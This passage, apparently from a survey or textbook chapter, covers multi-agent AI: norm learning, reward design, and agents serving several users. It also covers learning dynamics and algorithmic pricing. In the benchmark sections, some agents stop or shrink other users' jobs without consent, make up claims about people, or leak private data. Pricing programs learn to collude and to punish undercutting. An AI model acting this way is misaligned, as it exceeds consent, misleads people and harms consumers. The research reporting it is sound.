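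Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men smoke every part of an arrow, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. These practices are norms tied to Awá beliefs about masculinity and the spirit world. The one man who made extra-long arrows with bright feathers faced mockery and did not socialise with the rest of the village. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that inferred an arrow's purpose from its use in hunting might leave out the smoking and choose any feathers.

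In the model, members of a group meet in pairs, one as a possible victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is someone who punishes violations. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If a share θ of members are punishers, the victim's expected payoff is θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1, so the group is worth belonging to only if θ is above ½. Members don't know θ and must estimate it from experience.

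If a group has only important rules, a member risks losing 1 each time they observe a bystander. If nine in ten encounters fall under pointless rules, the member observes ten bystanders for each important encounter and has nothing at stake in nine of them. A newcomer who sees people object to bright feathers learns, at little risk, that they would probably object to theft.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents that had suddenly become unsure how many punishers there were. When 60% were punishers, about three-quarters of the groups with a high share of pointless rules survived the test period, keeping about half their members on average. Groups with fewer such rules lost more members. When only 40% were punishers, which made staying a mistake, the groups with many pointless rules broke up faster. The pointless rules thus helped members recognise whether a group was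 worth staying in.

This works only if punishers lose little by enforcing the rules. Suppose they lose 0.02 per encounter by showing that they will act. With ten encounters for each important one, they lose 0.2, which is all a victim can expect to gain when θ is 0.6. In the simulations, groups with many pointless rules collapsed quickly when punishers lost payoff at that rate. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the argument to agents that learn by reinforcement.

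The distinction also affects what a learner should expect elsewhere. Speed limits serve a similar purpose everywhere, but dress codes can differ for no reason, so an agent that treats both kinds of rule alike will apply some local rules where they don't hold. It may also choose badly when it cannot obey every rule. A robot carrying an injured person should be more willing to cut across a lawn than to speed past a school. However, a newcomer has trouble judging which rules are pointless. A rule against walking on the lawn may seem arbitrary to a robot that doesn't know the gardeners have just reseeded it.

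### Language models as newcomers

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell say a newcomer needs "normative competence", the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. Two tests from late 2026 suggest that language-model agents have only part of this ability.

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer in a simulated community, such as a café or a clothing shop, with a hidden norm. The 50 norms were arbitrary so that models could not know them from training. They included forbidden doors, unusual queue shapes and seats reserved for people in certain shirts. Anyone who broke the norm got a red X that everybody could see. After 200 steps of learning, the newcomer had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

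| Newcomer | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

The human figure overstates typical human performance because it uses the best performance on each norm rather than the average. The gap between 44.0% and 90.7% is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol could usually obey a norm it knew, so most of its failures came from not discovering the norm.

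The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves break this rule without penalty, but kept the belief until it was penalized itself. With the figures from the lawn example, three crossings that bystanders ignored would have cut the probability of a rule from 68% to about 0.2%. An agent that learns mainly from being penalized has to break rules to learn them, which burdens the people around it.

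Training helped a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some norms and tested it on others of the same type. Its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still barely learned from watching others.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija et al., 2026) used a less explicit sanction. A newcomer answered exam questions and could improve its answers by discussing them with two other agents, but they replied "No response." unless its message followed their norm, such as including a particular symbol or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". Newcomers that only had a record of past discussions mostly failed to learn the norm, even when they ran on a frontier model. A separate component that edited each message to fit the group's norms helped considerably.

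But the newcomers with this component also copied habits that nobody enforced, such as one agent's fondness for a particular word. Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents wordy habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, but the newcomers kept copying, ran short of space, and got worse at both answering the questions and following the norm. With the strongest model in the editing component, both scores fell by more than half.

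In NormGym, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook an irrelevant habit for the norm. But that test covered only eight norms, all of which the model had already mastered. The feedback was also clearer than real disapproval often is, because a red X shows exactly which move was wrong. Real disapproval is often closer to a silent refusal, which doesn't show what was wrong with a message.

### From what people do to what they ought to do

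Even a perfect learner would discover only what a group does and enforces. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that no such facts can show what is right. If few people are honest, it doesn't follow that dishonesty is ethical. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values they observe would make the inference valid, but Kim and colleagues reject that premise because people often cheat and whole societies have practised slavery. If designers show the machine only good behaviour, its ethics come from the designers' own principles, which they still have to justify.

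An earlier paper by the same authors, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), discusses a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians, and points out that it might have learned to jostle instead on a crowded New York street. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that more data would not help, because the same choice can express a moral commitment, a whim or conformity.

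The logical point is correct, but cheating is a weaker counterexample to norm learning than to imitation. People who cheat usually hide it, and others punish them when they find out, so an agent that notices punishment would learn that the group forbids cheating. Slavery is the harder case because slaveholding societies enforced it, and a competent norm learner would have learned to enforce it too.

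Kim and colleagues propose that a machine get its principles from reasoning and the facts needed to apply them from observation. One of their principles is that your reasons for an action must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone in that position stole, shops would install security and nobody would get away with it, so the thief's reasons fail the test. A machine can learn from observation whether shops would react that way. This approach keeps facts and principles separate, but people disagree about the principles, and the machine's designers would have to choose among them.

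Another reply treats existing rules as stored results of an agreement. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that an AI system could follow such rules in ordinary cases and, when circumstances change, ask what the people affected would agree to now. A sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles may no longer serve a purpose once the emergency is over. A robot that knew the lawn was closed to protect new seed could ask whether the rule still applied once the grass had grown. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) combines the two approaches, using norm-augmented Markov games to learn norms quickly and reasoning about agreement to adapt them. This reply still depends on the moral premise that what people would agree to matters, but that is much easier to accept than the premise that whatever people do is right. It also gives a reason to reject slavery, because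 enslaved people would not have agreed to it.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also want new institutions that classify conduct as acceptable or not. An agent could then consult a recognised authority instead of guessing from people's reactions. That would settle what the rule is and give people a place to contest it, although an institution can also be wrong.

Norms also change, and agents that learn them may slow the change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero model people whose AI assistants keep a running average of their users' past values and pull the users back towards it. If a user's values shift once and the assistant closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, it has covered only about 65% of the distance after ten steps. In the simulations, a strong pull towards outdated values could hold back both individuals and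 groups as conditions changed. The user may not notice, because an assistant that shares their outdated values still seems trustworthy.

Groups of norm-learning agents could have a similar effect without influencing anyone's values. Suppose the university drops its rule about the lawn, but most of the traffic is now robots that learned the rule by watching one another. A newcomer sees five of them go around the lawn and calculates a probability of 0.68, as before. But the five robots' choices are not independent evidence, and none of the robots has any evidence that a person still cares about the rule.

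## Setting objectives when there are several agents and several people

When one designer builds all the agents, the designer writes their reward functions, so nobody has to infer their values. But even a designer who knows exactly what the group should achieve may find it hard to decide what to reward each agent for.

Suppose a company has ten agents that can each use a shared server or stay off it. If n agents use it, each completes 10 − n jobs, and the others complete none. The company wants to maximize the total number of jobs completed, which is n(10 − n).

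### Individual, team and difference rewards

With individual rewards, each agent receives 1 for every job it completes, so it joins the server whenever it could complete at least one. If eight agents are already using the server, a ninth can still complete one job, so it joins. A tenth would complete none and has no reason to join. The nine users complete 9 jobs in total, whereas five users would have completed 25.

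The individual rewards add up exactly to the company's score, but agents that each pursue their own reward can still lower that score. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives an example in which six drivers have two routes between two towns. With three drivers on each route, every trip takes 83 units of time. A new link road then lets a driver combine the faster half of each route. The first driver to use it shortens their own trip by 2 units but adds 28 to the other five drivers' combined travel time. Once no driver can shorten their trip by switching, every trip takes 92 units.

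A team reward gives every agent the company's whole score. An agent on the server then has a reason to stay only if its presence raises that score, so the group stops at five users. A difference reward has the same effect by another route. It gives agent i

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ,

where G is the team's score and G₋ᵢ is what the score would have been without agent i. For a user of the server,

Dᵢ = n(10 − n) − (n − 1)(11 − n) = 11 − 2n.

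This equals the 10 − n jobs the user completes, minus the one job that each of the other n − 1 users loses because this user is on the server. An agent that stays off the server gets 0.

| Users | Jobs per user | Total jobs | Difference reward per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | −1 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | −7 |

With five users, each gets 1 for staying and would get 0 for leaving, while a sixth would get −1 for joining. Charging each user a toll of n − 1 would work too. Neither method determines which five agents use the server, so the agents still need a convention or a queue to decide this.

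Because G₋ᵢ doesn't depend on what agent i does, any change in i's behaviour changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. An agent therefore can't raise its own reward by lowering the team's score. Wolpert and Tumer, who had published the idea by 1999, call this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

Team rewards also have this property, but agents learn from them more slowly because everyone else's choices affect the score too. Suppose three agents are on the server and the score is 21. In the next round, a fourth agent joins as two of the three leave, and the score falls to 16. The newcomer's team reward drops by 5, so the agent learns to stay off. Its difference reward is 16 − 9 = 7, because the one other agent still on the server would have completed 9 jobs alone.

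*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a test with 168 simulated agents that each chose one night a week to visit a bar. A night was worth most to the group when six agents came. When the agents who came on a night split its value equally, the group did badly and got worse as the agents learned. Team rewards and difference rewards both led to the best possible result. When only one night counted, team rewards took 1,250 weeks to get there, five times as long as difference rewards. When all seven nights counted, the best arrangement was six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Team rewards took 6,500 weeks to reach it, more than 30 times as long as difference rewards.

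### What a difference reward requires

To compute a difference reward, the designer needs a formula for the team's score that still works when an agent is missing. The calculation also requires some information about what the other agents did. In the server example, this is the number of users. In the bar example, an agent's difference reward requires only the attendance on its own night, whereas a team reward requires the attendance on all seven nights.

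The designer can replace the agent's action, and everything the action affected, with a fixed default instead of predicting how history would have gone without the agent. The hard part is knowing what the action affected, because other agents may have reacted to it.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* shows how rewarding an agent for its own contribution to the group's score can go wrong when other agents follow it. Suppose two followers always copy their leader's choice of plan A or plan B. The group scores 1 when all three choose A and 0 when all three choose B, so the leader should choose A. The scoring formula also gives 2 when the followers choose A and the leader chooses B, though this never happens in practice. Suppose the leader's reward is the group's score minus the score the formula gives when the leader's choice is replaced with a default of B. The leader then gets 1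 − 2 = −1 for choosing A and 0 for choosing B, so it learns to choose B. If the followers' choices are also replaced with B, the leader gets 1 − 0 = 1 for choosing A.

Researchers are now adapting the idea to teams of language-model agents, where an agent that contributes nothing earns as much as the rest if they all share a reward. No formula gives the quality a report would have had without its editor, so the obvious way to measure the editor's contribution is to run the team again without it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that this takes too much computation when the agents write long texts, and proposes estimates that need less. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes the proposed method as covering a chain of two agents and prompting the second again without the first one's message.

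*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) emphasises that an agent's contribution also depends on which other agents are present. If two agents find the same bug, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a difference reward of 0, although the team needed one of them. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled, gives each of them half the credit.

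### One agent for several people

Difference rewards need someone to decide what counts as a good result, and people who share an agent may disagree about exactly that.

In the one-person assistance game, the person wants the robot to learn their true reward function. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their rewards, but each person cares only about their own reward and may increase it by misleading the robot.

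Suppose a robot sets an office's temperature to the average of what its two occupants request. Ana wants 20 degrees and Ben wants 24, so they get 22 if both are honest. If Ben asks for 28 instead, they get 24. Ana can respond by asking for less, but the dial only runs from 18 to 30. Once Ana asks for 18 and Ben for 30, the office is at 24 and neither can do better by changing their request. Ben gets what he wants because the dial leaves him more room to exaggerate than Ana has.

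A robot that learns by watching people can have the same weakness. One common method makes the robot's behaviour match the average of everyone's demonstrations, as measured by a set of features. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a person can quickly compute the best misleading demonstration. With N people, it should be as close as possible to N times the behaviour the person wants from the robot, minus the sum of the other people's demonstrations. For Ben, this gives 2 × 24 − 20 = 28. They compare the problem to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters got it to make racist comments in less than a day, partly by sending it extreme messages.

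A better rule sometimes solves the problem. If a third person joined the office and the robot chose the middle request, nobody could gain by exaggerating. This works because each person has one ideal temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that no good rule exists without some such restriction on what people want. For everyone to have a strategy that is best whatever the others do, the rule must let one person choose, allow only two outcomes, or pick at random between rules of these kinds.

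Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot learn from actions that have real consequences for the person. Suppose Ana and Ben first spend a week in separate rooms, where each sets their own heating. The robot then keeps their shared office at the average of the two settings. Ben loses 1 point per week for each degree away from 24. If he sets his own room to 28 to pretend he prefers it, he loses 4 points in the first week and gains 2 in every later week, so he benefits only if the robot runs the office for more than two weeks.

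The effect has been calculated for a vote with three voters and three options. For a third of the possible preferences, a voter could gain by lying if voting has no direct consequences. That share falls to a ninth if a voter's own choice matters to them as much as the result. Making people's own choices matter to them is least effective as a remedy when they train an agent briefly and then use it for years.

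Even honest people can give the robot too little information. Suppose two people value plan A at 0.51 and plan B at 0.49, while a third values B at 1 and A at 0. A robot that sees only their favourites will choose A, which is worth 1.02 in total, although B is worth 1.98.

### An agent for each person

If each person has their own agent, no agent has to choose between people, but the agents have to deal with one another. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) model this with two payoff tables for the same actions, one for the agents and one for their principals, the people they act for. Control fails when an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, and cooperation fails when the agents work badly together. Either failure can come from the agents' preferences or from a lack of ability, so the model has four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1.

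| Measure | What it compares | When it equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences and its principal's | The two have identical preferences |
| Individual capability | An agent's payoff and the best and worst it could have got, given what the others did | The agent makes the best reply |
| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences and the group's average payoff | All the agents have identical preferences |
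| Collective capability | The group's average payoff, its worst equilibrium and its best possible result | The group does as well as its members' individual abilities allow |

To measure individual alignment, Sourbut and colleagues first shift and rescale the two reward functions to a standard form, because doubling every reward doesn't change anyone's preferences. If the distance between the standardized functions is d, the alignment is 1 − d/2.

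Control isn't enough, as the example of the two ward robots shows. Each robot scored more by driving fast, whatever the other did. Suppose each wants exactly what its owner wants and always makes the best reply to the other. Both drive fast and score 1, when both could have scored 3, so their collective capability is 0. An agreement that raised their average score to 2 would raise their collective capability to ½.

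The loss can be far greater. Suppose two robots score 3 each if both drive slowly and 0.1 each if both drive fast. If only one drives fast, it scores 3.1 and the other scores 0. Each robot still does better by driving fast, whatever the other does. When both drive fast, each scores 2.9 less than if both had driven slowly, a loss of about 94% of the possible range of 3.1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this loss can come as close to 100% as you like, even when every agent serves its principal perfectly and the game has only one equilibrium.

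Agents can cooperate perfectly towards something their principals don't want. Even perfect cooperation combined with perfect control doesn't guarantee the best total for the principals. Suppose two assistants have one desk to assign. Ana values it at 10 and Ben at 4, but Ana's assistant gives 1 point to Ana getting it, and Ben's assistant gives 2 points to Ben getting it. Each assistant is perfectly aligned, since it scores an outcome higher when its own principal gets the desk. If they cooperate to maximise their total points, Ben gets the desk, and the principals' total is 4 instead of 10. To guarantee the best total, the agents must also be calibrated, which means they all scale their principals' interests by the same factor.

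These measures are hard to apply because they depend on payoffs that perhaps nobody fully knows. Estimating the agents' capabilities also requires watching them act alone and together.

### Does the group do well if each agent serves its user well?

Developers often test an agent with one user and hope that a group of them will also work well. The delegation results show that this can fail, although the proof uses deliberately extreme payoffs. Shen, Zhu and colleagues warn in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that agents trained to be aligned individually can still act in misaligned ways as a group. The question is becoming more practical, since Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes a shift from one person using a chat window to teams of people and agents working together.

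*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four environments. Three of the environments, with 74 of the scenarios, form the benchmark MAMUBench. In every scenario, the users' requests compete for something limited but leave room for compromise. A coordinator is a single agent that serves all the users. In a silent team, each user has their own agent and the agents can't message one another, while in a communicating team they can. The study usually ran each arrangement 20 times.

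In the shared-budget environment (25 scenarios), 4 to 16 researchers run overnight jobs on one budget of tokens, the small units of text that an AI model produces. In one scenario, four researchers need 288 million tokens but have only 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs are for a launch decision on Monday, Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, Omar's jobs are routine, and Rosa's can wait until Friday. The budget would cover all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's. But every job starts automatically and takes about 15 hours, so if no agent intervenes, the budget runs out when the jobs are about a third done, and none finishes.

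With Claude Opus 5, the coordinators reached 64% of the best possible value, communicating teams reached 30%, and silent teams reached 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

A smaller share of agents acted in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted at some point, but only 10% of those in teams of sixteen did. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. The GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because somebody had to cut jobs when the budget couldn't cover them all.

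### Code, patients and dinner

In the merge-queue environment, four users each want a code change merged before a release deadline, but they share one or two machines for testing the changes. Communicating teams merged 81% of the achievable value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators merged 92% and 93%. The coordinators almost always merged the more valuable of two changes first, whereas the teams did so less than half the time. The gap was smaller than in the shared-budget task, and the evidence is weaker because there were only three scenarios.

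In the clinic (24 scenarios), urgent patients phone a practice whose calendar is full. An agent must book each one in time and rebook the routine patient who loses a slot. In half the scenarios, the urgent patient gives all the relevant facts in one call. In the other half, the facts arrive over two to five calls, and in a team, different agents may take them. The table shows how often both patients got a suitable appointment.

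| Model | Coordinator, one call | Team, one call | Coordinator, several calls | Team, several calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

For the GPT models, most of the gap appeared when the facts were scattered. Opus 5's teams did about equally badly whether or not the facts were scattered, and for most of the patients they failed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. These agents tended to book the patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department.

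Silent teams, which could still read shared patient notes, matched or beat communicating teams for every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for communicating teams in the same runs.

In the personal-assistant environment (25 scenarios), 4 to 16 users share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a specific request, such as for only a side dish. Coordinators fulfilled that request about twice as often as communicating teams. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view in only 47% to 67% of cases. When it didn't, the final order was much less likely to respect the request. In most runs, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request. Paliskara and colleagues used a Claude model as judge, and it found an invented claim about somebody in more than half of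 the runs with Claude models. They didn't check its judgements against human judgement.

Many of the agents served their own users badly, so these results don't cleanly test whether serving each user well produces a good result for the group. An agent that never acts fails its own user too, as does one that orders dinner before reading its messages. The merge queue comes closer to a clean test, because an agent that gets a minor change merged early has done its job for its user but held up something more important. A developer who tested each agent alone could miss both kinds of failure.

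### Remedies for the teams

The remedies differed between environments. In the shared-budget task, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own. Teams with any version of the lead did better than the team without one. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, the teams with four and eight users beat the coordinator. But every lead was told to spend the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator was told only to "Do your best for everyone." A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done as well.

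In the merge queue, teams with a lead reached 97% of the achievable value. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the release manager's order of priority. Sonnet 5 agents did too, but they also needed an instruction to drop the last change.

Clinic teams improved when their agents had instructions to book urgent patients the same day, to act on facts they heard from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The coordinators, which did not have these instructions, scored 84.3% and 74.2%.

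The experimenters reran cases in which the team of personal assistants had failed. Rerunning them unchanged succeeded 45.5% of the time with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5, and letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rates to 73.1% and 62.3%.

### The case against a single coordinator

If coordinators do better, the simplest policy would be to let one agent serve everyone. The main objection is that this would give that agent, and whoever controls it, a great deal of information and power.

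In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models as a single agent serving several users. They point out that such an agent may see more than any of its users can. In one test, the agent guards a salary database that an HR director may query and an engineer may not, and some users falsely claim to have permission. The models violated privacy more often as conversations went on. In another test, users of different ranks gave conflicting instructions, and even leading models often failed to apply the ranking consistently. Paliskara and colleagues scored whether the work got done, so a coordinator would have lost no points for revealing one user's secrets to another.

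A coordinator also decides who gets nothing. Rosa didn't mind waiting until Friday, but another user might, and that user would have no agent to argue for them. Whoever writes the coordinator's instructions can decide how much each person's interests count, so one party controls how the calibration problem from delegation games is resolved.

The coordinator's advantage might also shrink as people get used to it. The simulated researchers said honestly how much their jobs mattered, and Omar described his own as routine. If the coordinator always funded whichever work sounded most important, a real person in Omar's position would soon learn to exaggerate, as Ben did with the heating. Wolpert and Tumer add that systems with a central manager can be brittle and hard to scale.

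This objection applies much more strongly to one agent that knows and decides everything than to coordination in general. A rule that agents must read their messages before checking out gives nobody new power, and a published order of priority can work without a lead. Even in the shared-budget task, a lead that only advised the other agents improved the result. Each user can therefore keep their own agent and keep their information private while a lead handles only the shared resource.

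Somebody still has to set priorities when there aren't enough resources for everyone. An employer has the authority to rank its researchers' jobs, but rival companies whose agents share a market or a public road may not recognise anyone as having that authority. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that shared workspaces can arise without anyone appointing a lead.

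## What goes wrong when learners adapt to one another

When nobody has the authority to set priorities, agents can still adjust to one another, but this may not be enough. Even if every agent keeps changing its policy in ways that bring it more reward, the group may not improve.

Suppose 100 drivers choose between a north road and a south road every morning, and a trip takes half a minute for each car on the chosen road. Yesterday 60 drivers went north, which took them 30 minutes, and 40 went south, which took 20. A northern driver who switched alone would save nearly ten minutes. But if all 60 switch today, the south road carries 100 cars and everybody's trip takes 50 minutes, compared with an average of 26 yesterday. If all 100 drivers respond by going north tomorrow, their trips will take 50 minutes again.

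Each driver's change would have been an improvement if the other drivers had not changed too. The argument depends on adding up these improvements, but they cannot all happen together. Even when learning converges, the outcome can be bad for the agents or for people outside the group.

### A target that moves

Q-learning, the method behind one of Littman's football programs, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in state s. After each step the agent updates one entry:

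Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. A single agent in a Markov decision process will learn the optimal policy this way if it keeps trying every action in every state and gradually reduces α.

That guarantee no longer holds when the other agents are learning too, because they are part of the environment. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. For example, a driver may expect the south road to take 20 minutes when trips there start to take 50. With α at 0.1 and no weight on the future, the estimate rises to 23 after one trip and to about 40 after ten, and by then the other drivers have probably changed routes again. A larger α would let the estimate catch up faster, but would also make it more sensitive to chance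 variation in trip times.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, attribute the lack of general convergence guarantees for Q-learning in games to this problem. Several Q-learners may never settle, and if they do, they may not be in equilibrium. In the paper's pricing experiments, nearly all the learners settled, but only once they had almost stopped exploring.

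### Learning that never settles

In some games, agents can follow sensible learning rules and still move steadily away from equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses a number x and wants the product xy to be large, while the other chooses y and wants it to be small. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves its own result fastest, given the other's current choice. With steps of 0.1, the new values are

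x′ = x + 0.1y and y′ = y − 0.1x.

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²), so the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √1.01 at every step. After 100 steps it is 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 times what it was at the start. The players spiral outwards, going round once every 63 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward movement but don't stop it. With steps of 0.01, the players need 1,000 steps to turn through about the same angle, and they end up about 5% further out than they began.

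There are limits to what a better learning rule can achieve. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that when players continuously adjust to one another's current choices without using one another's payoffs, no deterministic rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) allowed rules to use all players' payoffs. They still found games in which no continuous rule that computes the players' next policies from their current ones leads to equilibrium from every starting point.

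These theorems don't rule out success in particular games. One approach is to look at the players' average choices instead of their latest ones. Over the first full turn of the spiral, the average position is only 0.06 from the equilibrium, although the players finish the turn 1.37 away. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. More generally, if both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret close to zero, their average policies come close to an equilibrium. In the xy game, they would have to shrink their steps over time, or the average would eventually spiral away from the equilibrium too. A designer can train two agents against each other and then release the average policy. Agents that learn while in use don't have this option, because they have to act on their current policy.

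The other response is to modify the update. For example, each player can work out where an ordinary step would take them both, then step from its original position in the direction that would have been best at the predicted position. The table shows the players' distance from equilibrium after 100 steps, starting from a distance of 1.

| How the players update | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
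| Both step at the same time | 1.64 |
| They take turns | Between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Both look ahead before stepping | 0.61 |

If only one learner looks ahead, the two circle the equilibrium at a nearly constant distance, much as they do when they take turns. The remedy therefore works only if both designers adopt it, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but much harder between competitors.

### Settling for 7 when 11 is available

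Learners that share a reward are more likely to settle, but they can settle too early. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) illustrates this with the climbing game. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward shown in the table.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
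| A plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| A plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both agents start by exploring at random. Against a random partner, action 3 gives A an average reward of 1.7 and B 3.7, while every other action averages below −5. Both therefore drift towards action 3, where they get 5. A then discovers that action 2 yields 6 when B plays action 3. Once A switches, B does better by playing action 2 as well, and they reach 7.

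They stay there because an agent that tries action 1 while its partner plays action 2 gets −30, so each failed attempt to reach 11 lowers its estimate of action 1's value. If B chooses only between actions 1 and 2, A does better with action 1 than with action 2 only when B plays action 1 more than 47% of the time. But a partner that has settled on action 2 and explores at random in one round out of ten plays action 1 only about 3% of the time.

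Both agents already receive the team's whole score, so better reward design wouldn't help. The agents could instead remember the best reward each action has brought, not the average. Both would then remember 11 for action 1 and keep choosing it. But when rewards are partly random, one lucky result can make a bad action look best forever.

### How pricing programs keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues studied agents that settled on something much better for themselves. They simulated two firms with similar products, each of which let a Q-learning program choose one of 15 prices in every period. A unit costs 1 to make, and firm 1 sells

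q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

units when the prices are p₁ and p₂. If the firms met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.473, and each would earn 0.223. If they shared the profits of a monopoly, both would charge about 1.925 and earn 0.337 each.

Either firm can gain in the short run by undercutting the other. If one cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.925, it earns about 0.41 in that period, about 0.07 more than if it had kept its price at 1.925. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a patient firm can still do better by not cutting. If both firms charge 1.473 for ever after the cut, the first loses about 0.11 in every later period, so the cut is a mistake if the discount factor is above roughly 0.4. The discount factor in the main experiment was 0.95, but two programs learning by trial and error might still not reach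 high prices.

The programs did find high prices. Each one saw only the two prices from the previous period, started by choosing at random, and experimented less over time. Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (the competitive outcome) to 100% (full monopoly profit). Across a wide range of settings for learning and experimentation, the programs reached 70% to 90%. In the main experiment they averaged 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. About a quarter of the two-firm sessions ended with prices repeating in a two-period cycle, and another 12% ended in a longer cycle.

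The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. To find out what kept prices up, the experimenters forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money overall. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

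In a typical setting, learning this took 850,000 periods, or more than a year and a half if prices were set once a minute, though profits began to rise much earlier.

Most other learning methods don't behave this way, at least when the products are identical and every customer buys from the cheaper seller. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learners with one another and with copies of themselves for ten million periods. One, called UCB, makes an optimistic estimate of the profit at each price and picks the price with the highest estimate. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. Two UCB learners paired with each other stayed close to the highest price allowed.

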